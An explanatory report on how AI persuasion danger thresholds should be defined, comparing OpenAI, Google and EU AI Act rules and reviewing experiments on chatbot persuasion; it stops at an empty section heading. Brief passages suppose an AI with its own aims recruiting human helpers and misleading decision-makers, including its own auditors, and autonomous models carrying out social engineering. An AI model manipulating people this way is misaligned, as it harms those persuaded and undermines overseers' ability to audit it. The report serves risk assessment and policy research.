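# Attitude change, action or lasting change: which outcome should define dangerous AI persuasion

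## What are the three outcomes, and why must a danger threshold choose among them?

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system's output to change what people believe or do. The system may be a chatbot talking with one person or a model writing messages for thousands, and the aim may come from whoever runs the system or from the system itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes "a belief or action" and that a person could in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through evidence and argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents the facts, but acknowledges that many real conversations mix the two. The "or" in the definition matters for regulation because a system may be good at changing beliefs and poor at changing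 actions, or the reverse.

People fear several different harms. Chatbots that talk to voters in large numbers could swing an election. Fraudsters could use them to persuade people to hand over money, and spies and thieves could use them to get employees to disclose secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) records attempts to obtain both money and sensitive information in this way. An AI system with aims of its own could recruit human helpers, and Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that it could do this before it can act in the world by itself. Such a system could also mislead decision-makers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that these could include the people who audit it.

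AI developers and regulators try to prevent harms like these by setting danger thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or effect at which they treat a system as dangerous and require safeguards. They set these thresholds in advance so that safeguards are in place before the harm occurs and nobody can decide at launch that the level a system has reached is acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two main kinds of danger threshold. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold limits what a system can do, and is used as a proxy for risk because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely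 mainly on capability thresholds for now. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes this approach. It defines "critical capability levels" (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds that a model should reach first. Reaching an alert threshold triggers a closer assessment, and the gap between that threshold and the CCL provides a safety buffer between rounds of testing. One CCL concerns manipulation, and its wording covers both beliefs and behaviour.

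*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. "Very persuasive" doesn't meet that requirement because it is vague in more than one way.

First, whether an AI system counts as very persuasive depends on what it is compared with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had them discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and asked again. The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When a follow-up study limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, its lead disappeared against debaters who had since received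 coaching. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, proposes four tiers (the median human, the median professional, the best humans, and anything beyond them) and places current systems between the first two. That is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, because the systems' visible influence in the world is small.

The phrase also doesn't specify the population. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested one Google model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and the Indian results differed from those of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Nor does the phrase specify whether the effect is measured minutes or months after the conversation. A usable threshold would have to read something like "raises the share of adults in this country who do X within Y weeks by at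 least Z percentage points, compared with a neutral conversation". Most of these details can be settled with care, but X is harder because people disagree about what kind of outcome it should be.

### What changes, and for how long

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a party, a vaccine or a charity. Persuasion researchers measure attitude change as a shift in what people say they believe, prefer or support, usually on a rating scale just after the conversation. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure this, and some risk assessors require nothing more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, counts a significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion, whether or not the person acts on it or the shift lasts.

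An intention is what a person says they will do. It lies between attitude and behaviour, and researchers can easily mistake it for behaviour because saying "I will give" seems close to giving. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reviews evidence that experiments producing medium-to-large changes in intention produce only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

A behavioural outcome is something a person does and a researcher can observe. Observation matters because self-reports can give different results from objective measures. In one meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, people's intentions and their sense of control over the behaviour together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% when behaviour was measured objectively.

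Two petition experiments show the difference between intention and behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they were interested in signing a petition anonymously, which is closer to an intention. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Willing participants could go on to a separate website, and they counted as signers only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button. A behaviour is a costly action if it also requires the person to give up money or time, take a risk or put their reputation at stake. Akbulut and colleagues included a small costly action by letting participants donate part of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit, which they did not know was fictitious.

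Durable change is a change in attitude or behaviour that researchers can still measure after a stated time. "Durable" means little without that time, because an effect that lasts two weeks may be gone after three months.

It is tempting to arrange all this as a ladder, with a changed answer at the bottom, an action in the middle and a lasting change at the top, so that a system that reaches a higher rung must have passed the lower ones. But "what changed?" and "for how long?" are separate questions. Someone whom a chatbot convinces that the voting system is unfair may think so for twenty years and never sign, give or march. Someone else may wire money to a fraudster in the afternoon and by evening not believe a word of the story. A third person may have supported a charity all along and give to it today because a chatbot asked, with no change of attitude at all. (Political scientists call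 this last case mobilisation: getting people who already agree to act.)

Psychologists already distinguish whether an attitude lasts from whether it affects behaviour. Conner and Norman cite a definition of a strong attitude as one that shows both "durability and impactfulness", meaning that it persists and resists change, and that it guides thought and behaviour. The two qualities tend to occur together. Across seven studies of physical activity, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when they stayed stable over time and at only 0.27 when they did not. This is a reason to expect lasting changes to matter more for action, but measuring one quality does not establish the other.

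For behaviour, duration can refer to either the behaviour itself or its consequences. A monthly gift that continues for a year is a durable change in behaviour, while a vote is a single act whose consequences may last for years even if the voter never votes again.

### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers cannot observe what people who had a persuasive conversation would have said or done without it, so they randomly assign participants to a conversation or a control group. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the conversation.

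The meaning of a zero effect depends on what the control group did. In both studies led by Hackenburg, the control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, so a zero effect means that the persuasive conversation had no influence. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. A zero effect there means that the chatbot influenced people no more than the cards did, though both may have influenced them. In their health experiments, one version of the chatbot strengthened existing leanings less often than the cards did.

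The table below shows an invented experiment. A thousand people talk to a chatbot that argues for a charity, and another thousand talk to a chatbot about a neutral subject. Average support for the charity starts at 50 in both groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three months later, the researchers survey the same participants again, which is called a re-contact. The example assumes that everyone answers.

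| Invented result | Charity chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support, same day | 62 | 50 | 12 points |
| Share who donate, same day | 14% | 10% | 4 percentage points |
| Average support, three months later | 53 | 50 | 3 points |
| Share who donate when asked again, three months later | 10% | 10% | 0 |

On the first row the chatbot looks strong, close to what frontier systems achieved relative to a neutral chat in the debating experiment. On the second it looks moderate, with 40 extra donors in every thousand. Support three months later is only slightly raised, and on the last row the chatbot looks harmless. A regulator who set the danger threshold at "10 points" would block or allow this system depending on which row the threshold applied to.

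Researchers commonly express the first two differences in percentage points, but the units differ. The 4 is a share of people. The 12 is an average movement along a scale, which could mean that everyone moved 12 points or that one person in five moved 60 and the rest stayed where they were. To measure how many people change sides, Akbulut and colleagues count "flips" across the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 45 does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 12-point effect on policy issues in the same column of a table as a 40-point rise in the error rate in a sabotage experiment. The table includes a note that the measures differ, and the two effects should not be ranked by size.

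Scales differ too, and a standardised effect puts them on a common footing by dividing the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, who used seven-point scales, calculate it for each person as

standardised change = (rating after − rating before) / standard deviation of the ratings before

and then compare the treated group with the control group. If the standard deviation in the invented experiment is 25, the 12-point effect comes to 0.48. Among people whose views lay closer together, with a standard deviation of 15, the same 12 points would come to 0.8.

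For actions, some researchers report an odds ratio. The odds of donating are the share who donate divided by the share who do not. They are 14/86, or 0.163, after the charity chatbot and 10/90, or 0.111, after the neutral one. The ratio of the two is about 1.47, where 1 would mean no effect. An odds ratio doesn't show how common the action is. A rise from 1% to just under 1.5% gives the same 1.47 but means about 5 extra donors per thousand people, compared with 40 in the chatbot example.

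All of these figures are uncertain because of chance. With a thousand people in each group, the 4-point effect on donations has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. The zero in the last row has a margin of about 2.6 points either way, so it doesn't rule out a small lasting effect.

The retained share is the effect at re-contact divided by the immediate effect in the same people. Here it is 3/12, or 25%, for support and nothing for donations. Using the same people matters because many participants in real studies never come back. If those who return had moved by only 8 points on the first day, their retained share would be 3/8, or about 38%, and dividing by the original 12 would understate how well the effect had lasted.

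The table does not show whether the 40 extra donors are people whose support rose. Their support could just as well have started at 90 and stayed there. The charity also keeps the 40 gifts despite the zero in the last row. If it were a fraud, those donors would still have lost their money three months later, whatever they then thought of the charity.

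## Which outcome do company frameworks and laws name?

AI developers and legislators have already had to name an outcome. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made an early attempt in December 2023 in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). The framework listed four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Each had four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that still scored High after safeguards, and to stop developing one that still scored Critical.

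### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI defined the persuasion category as the risk of "convincing people to change their beliefs (or act on)" content that a model generates. The grammar is muddled, but the "or" means that either a change in belief or an action would count.

The three lower levels compare the model with human persuaders. A Low model is about as persuasive as a poor article. A Medium model matches typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, and a High model matches a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes human effort, whereas a model could produce persuasion at any level up to its own at almost no cost. A Medium model would therefore be dangerous even though it persuades no better than an ordinary person, because using it would be like hiring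 a huge and very cheap workforce.

None of these comparisons specifies which outcome to measure. An op-ed may change many readers' opinions but lead almost none of them to act, while a canvasser may change few minds but get supporters to vote. An evaluator could compare a model with either one by measuring opinions on a rating scale or by counting actions, and the two methods could put the same model at different levels. OpenAI mixes the two outcomes in its reasons for the Medium level, citing biased journalism, which influences opinions, as well as get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams, which succeed only if people act.

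The High level is also hard to test. OpenAI gave no example of a country-wide change agent, and its justification was circular, since it said that a model at this level would have a similar risk profile to a country-wide change agent. Even if it had given one, an experiment cannot reproduce the office, reputation and years of exposure that a national leader's influence depends on.

The Critical level no longer uses a human benchmark. A model reaches it if it can convince "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". The definition now requires action, and because that action goes against the person's interest, it is close to what researchers would call a costly action. OpenAI associated this level with controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy. Requiring action makes sense at least for extracting secrets, since an employee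 can come to think better of a spy without disclosing anything.

But "almost anyone" is a very high threshold. If a fraudster contacts a million people and persuades one in a hundred to hand over their savings, there are ten thousand victims, yet the model that wrote the messages would still be far from Critical. OpenAI also didn't explain "natural interest", so it's unclear whether the term covers someone who gives $50 to a famine appeal and may be glad to have done so. No level described a model that gets some people, rather than nearly all, to act against their interests, so an evaluator would have had to rate that model by comparing it with human fraudsters.

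OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and left the details of testing for later. Sixteen months later it dropped the category.

### The removal of persuasion, and its partial return

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must now meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
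- **Measurable:** tests exist that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with those resources.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

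OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but didn't say which of them it fails. Severity seems most likely, because a stolen election could do enormous damage without killing anyone, and its cost in dollars would be very hard to estimate.

On the other criteria, the case for removal is fairly good if "persuasion" means a shift in attitudes, and weaker if it means action. Attitudes can shift back, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable, and a rating scale may not closely track the potential for a catastrophe. But a bank transfer or a disclosed password takes effect at once, and a researcher can count how many people comply. Whether persuasion meets the "net new" criterion is arguable under either definition. Propagandists and fraudsters could already persuade people in 2021, but OpenAI originally worried that AI would make persuasion nearly free, and the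 criterion includes cost.

OpenAI also gave practical reasons. Its rules and policies prohibit using its products to manipulate political views or for political campaigning or lobbying. It said it would keep studying persuasion and investigating influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state legislation for content provenance (records of where content came from).

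These reasons are open to objection. A ban on misuse does not show that a capability is harmless. OpenAI also has safeguards that aim to stop people using its models to make biological weapons, yet it still tracks that capability. It tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, because it wants to know what a determined adversary could extract. Provenance helps people recognise a fake video, but it does little for someone in a long text conversation who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

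OpenAI could also have made persuasion a "Research Category", a group the same document introduced for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into this group and promised further work on measuring the capabilities in it. It didn't move persuasion there, explaining that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, although that is true of everything in the group. The Research Category for long-range autonomy still includes one form of persuasion, because it covers models that can carry out an attack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information, so the remaining outcome is behavioural.

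In OpenAI's defence, the 2023 levels were nearly impossible to test, and a threshold that nobody can test gives little protection. But the decision means that no level of persuasive ability blocks a launch by itself under the second version, whereas a High score for persuasion would have done so under the beta version.

OpenAI brought persuasion back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations. These include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". The definition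 no longer mentions belief, but the examples include coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. A campaign that changed millions of people's opinions but not their votes would fit that example but arguably not the definition.

OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three categories but none for manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after deployment may suit manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can reveal influence operations against real targets, which a laboratory study cannot. But it can begin only after people have access to the model, and someone who detects a campaign still has to decide whether to judge it by the opinions or the behavior it changed.

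### Google's "beliefs and behavior"

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if its manipulative capabilities would let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. Google labelled the level exploratory in version 3.0 of the framework (September 2025). In version 3.1 (April 2026), it kept the wording and raised only the recommended security for the model's files.

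That version appears to be current. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) found no later edition in late September, and the version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page also ends with 3.1. Google still assessed manipulation in October, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Read strictly, "beliefs and behavior" requires a change in both. A chatbot that convinces people the voting system is unfair without getting them to act would not qualify, nor would one that gets existing supporters of a charity to donate without changing their views. On a looser reading, the phrase describes influence in general, and a large enough effect on either beliefs or behavior would qualify. Journalists have sometimes shortened the phrase. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) introduced the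 category as models that can change users' beliefs, before quoting the full definition.

Google's tests don't resolve the ambiguity. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them while the rest read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Researchers measured belief by a numerical opinion score before and after, and behaviour by willingness to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. They then used odds ratios to compare the chatbot with the flashcards. Google reported that the results were not close to its alert thresholds, but it gave neither the thresholds nor a rule for combining the two measures. Depending on that rule, a model that greatly changed opinions but had no effect on donations could pass or fail.

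The harm requirement favours the strict reading but doesn't prove it. Google says in the same report that its framework focuses on "outcome harms", the effects of manipulation on people and society. "Process harms", by contrast, arise when a system bypasses someone's reasoning, whatever the effects. Most severe outcome harms require someone to act, such as by voting, paying, attacking or refusing treatment. But Google also counts psychological harm, which a changed belief alone can cause.

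Google also leaves the size of the effect open. It attaches no number to "substantially", doesn't list the "high stakes contexts" in the definition, and doesn't define "severe". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the research organisation GovAI criticises the framework for not explaining how severe harm differs in practice from significant harm. The reviewer is writing about weapons, for which Google has a lower, "tracked" capability level to catch significant harm. Manipulation has no tracked level, so a model that could do significant but not severe harm by manipulating people would reach no threshold, except possibly the alert threshold.

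Google does specify the comparison, defining "additional" harm as harm beyond what would happen in a world without generative AI. This keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, so a model that is only as manipulative as the last one can still reach the level. The protection is weaker when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it may then consider that other companies' public models are equally capable and have fewer safeguards.

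The manipulation level is in the framework's part on misuse, where a human "threat actor" exploits the model. An AI system that persuaded people for its own purposes would fall under the separate part on misalignment, which has no threshold for persuasion. Both cases involve the same capability, so a test for one would also inform the other, but the duty to respond depends on who is assumed to be directing the system.

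Some risk assessors rely on attitudes alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* counts a shift of opinion as success and tests for it by having one language model try to persuade another. Such tests are cheap and quick to repeat with each new model. But they measure changes in a model's stated answers, which are less direct evidence of human behaviour than people's survey answers.

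### What the EU prohibits

European legislators chose behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits certain AI systems whose purpose or result is a material distortion in how "a person or a group of persons" behaves. It is a ban on a practice, and so differs in kind from a company's capability threshold, but it too has to name an outcome. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, stresses that the conditions are cumulative, so a case must meet all of them:

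1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. People consequently take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. (This condition was already in the provisional agreement on the Act, which Algolia's *Article 5* reproduces.)
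5. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A changed attitude satisfies none of these by itself. A person who comes to distrust the voting system but does nothing has taken no decision. European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* does mention attitudes when discussing the techniques, describing stimuli that people don't consciously register but that can still influence "attitudes or behaviours". But the prohibition itself depends on behaviour, and the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat distortion of behaviour as one of the main components.

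Fraud fits the conditions well. *The AI Act explained*, by the Dutch law firm Holla, gives the example of a chatbot that clones a relative's voice to ask for money. The victim may discover the deception within an hour, but by then has already decided to pay and lost the money. One victim may be enough to meet the conditions, whereas Google's level requires harm at severe scale and OpenAI's Critical level requires the ability to influence almost anyone.

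The condition on techniques narrows the ban considerably. It would not cover a chatbot that used accurate arguments to get a million people to change their vote. The same chatbot might well have scored High under OpenAI's 2023 levels, because those measured persuasive power regardless of method. Google's wording falls between the two, since it requires "manipulative capabilities" but lists no prohibited techniques.

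Political harm is harder to fit under the ban, even when the techniques are deceptive. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban's purpose, describes significant harm as including, "in particular", important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. The phrase "in particular" leaves room for other harms, but someone who voted differently because a chatbot lied to them has not obviously lost health or money.

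The fourth condition, like a control group in an experiment, involves a comparison with what people would have done otherwise. But an experiment measures this difference for groups, not individuals. The invented experiment with the charity chatbot gives good evidence of about 40 extra donations, but nobody can tell which of the 140 donors would have kept their money. A regulator with a single complainant would need other evidence, such as the transcript of the conversation. The reference to "a group of persons" may make statistical evidence more useful where many people used the same system.

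The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after the ban took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The meaning of "materially" and "appreciably" therefore remains largely untested. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

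### How long must a change last?

The table sets out the texts in date order, with the AI Act placed at the date when its ban took effect.

| Text | What must change | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Dec 2023, Low to High | Belief or action | Human persuaders | Not part of the level |
| OpenAI, Dec 2023, Critical | Action against "natural interest", by almost anyone | Nothing stated | Not part of the level |
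| Article 5(1)(a), Feb 2025 | Behaviour, through a decision | What the person would otherwise have decided | Significant, and actual or reasonably likely |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | No persuasion category | – | – |
| Google, Sept 2025 and Apr 2026 | Beliefs and behaviour | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Behaviour, but no level set | Nothing stated | Severe, such as over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

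Every row that names an outcome includes behaviour, and attitudes alone are enough only where a row lists them as one of two options. The only numbers in the texts are for deaths and dollars of damage. None of the texts specifies how many points of attitude change, or how many extra people acting, would make such harm likely, so evaluators have no threshold to compare their experimental results with.

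No text in the table states how long a change must last. The closest is Google's phrase "over the course of interactions", which describes the period in which the model influences the user, so a change that built up over six months of conversations and vanished a week later would satisfy it. OpenAI's 2025 criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" also concerns time, but it applies to the harm and not to the state of mind that led to it.

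Google's reasons for its security recommendation hint that duration matters. It argues against very costly protection partly because manipulation does harm at a "lower velocity" than other threats. If harm builds slowly, either the effects of persuasion must last or someone must keep renewing them. Yet in the procedure Google DeepMind (2026) describes for its manipulation studies, researchers measure attitudes and behaviour after the conversation and then debrief the participants, without contacting them again months later.

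Google's definition does not specify whether an evaluator should look for a "substantial" change on the day of the conversation or months later. This omission matters a great deal for an election, because an opinion that a chatbot changes in June affects the result only if it lasts until polling day or has already led to some action, such as an early vote. It doesn't matter for fraud, because the harm is complete once the money has gone.

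## What does a shift in stated attitudes show, and what does it leave out?

The frameworks and laws don't specify how large a dangerous change would be, so any estimate has to start from published experiments, nearly all of which measure attitudes. One reason is that people expect political campaigns to use AI mainly to shift opinions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* argues that testing for attitude change is therefore the most direct way to evaluate such uses. It also describes persuasion as a path to voting and joining social movements, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour in their petition experiments.

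Another reason studies rely on self-reports is ethical. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objects that the study measured no real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The researchers replied that they had debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting anyone's vote, which left them with self-reports.

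### How far conversations move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants gave ratings before and after the conversation, as in the debating experiment described earlier, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

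Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model, which moved them by 6 to 7 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation added 2.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 points for its GPT-4.5, making it 41% and 52% more persuasive than the message. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Its studies were much smaller and could have missed a three-point gap, and they also covered a different country and different issues.

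The table shows how much various changes to the AI system added to its effect.

| Change to the system | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
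| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter, a common worry about AI, made the least difference. The third row matters more for danger thresholds. The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. With its help, the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who downloads an open model could do the same, so a model below an attitude threshold at release may later exceed it. The most persuasive combinations of settings moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

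The debating experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used mostly newer models, on ten UK policy issues. Ordinary crowd workers moved people by 4.7 points relative to a neutral chat. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved them by 6.9 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowd workers by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems averaged 13.9 points across the first two studies (the earlier figures of about 13 points, and of a 4.6-point lead over elite debaters, pool all three). Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them raised their effect only to 9.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points.

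Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. Lin and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) before and after three rounds of messages with a chatbot. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters only 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-digit effects for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

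### Why more claims mean more persuasion

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell much more than their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well the AI understood them.

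Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. In the earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than an instruction to provide information.

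These are correlations, and a persuader who makes more claims may differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by telling some chatbots not to use facts, which made them less persuasive in both Canada and Poland. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre normally raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points without facts. But the instruction also banned reasoning and critical thinking, and a referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoning together matter, but it can't separate their effects.

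False claims appear to be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Yet the settings that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

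### What an average shift can hide

Suppose ten people rate a proposed tax from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as support. Three chatbots each argue for the tax with an identical group of ten, and a control group's ratings stay the same.

| | Ratings of the ten people | Average rise | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 60, 65, 70, 80, 90 | – | 5 |
| After chatbot A | 18, 28, 38, 43, 48, 68, 73, 78, 88, 98 | 8 | 5 |
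| After chatbot B | 10, 20, 30, 75, 80, 60, 65, 70, 80, 90 | 8 | 7 |
| After chatbot C | 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 80, 85, 90, 95, 95 | 8 | 5 |

All three chatbots have an average effect of 8 points. Chatbot A moved everyone slightly but changed nobody's side. Chatbot B left eight people where they were and turned two opponents into supporters, which would turn a tied vote into a seven-to-three win. Chatbot C made supporters more enthusiastic, which might help raise money or turnout, but it converted nobody. Under an attitude threshold of 8 points, all three would count as equally dangerous.

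A referee pointed out to Lin and colleagues that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the rating scale has changed their view very little. They agreed that this matters, and had also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4. In Canada and Poland, the shift among people who had not initially supported the candidate was about 10 points. These answers are stated intentions rather than votes, though they are closer to votes than ratings are.

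Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also counted conversions. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders. Some of that 48% would probably have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat, because people close to the middle don't always give the same rating twice. The AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points over humans is therefore more informative than the 48%. This lead suggests that the AI's higher average did not come only from people who already agreed, as chatbot C's did.

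### The case for an attitude threshold

Attitude tests are cheap enough that a developer could repeat them for every new model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80 in participant pay, and a thousand would cost about £2,800.

Attitude ratings are also sensitive, because everyone's rating can move a little, whereas a yes-or-no action changes only among the few people who are close to taking it. In the invented charity experiment described earlier, a thousand people in each group were barely enough to detect a 4-point rise in donations. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25, fewer than 70 people in each group would be enough to detect the 12-point rise in support as reliably. Adjusting for each person's first rating, as these researchers do, reduces the number further. With very large samples, researchers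 can detect differences as small as the 0.4 points that personal information added.

A common scale makes persuaders easier to compare. Researchers can ask people the same questions about the same policies after conversations with different models, debaters or canvassers, and rank them by the results. An action such as giving to a particular charity depends more on the cause and the size of the request.

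An evaluator can also measure attitudes without causing the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent, such as people losing their savings or voting under a chatbot's influence. The tests still carry some risk, because a record of which conversations changed people's minds could also be used to train a more persuasive model. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported both sets of UK experiments, doesn't allow most transcripts from the debating experiments to be shared.

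### Objections to an attitude threshold

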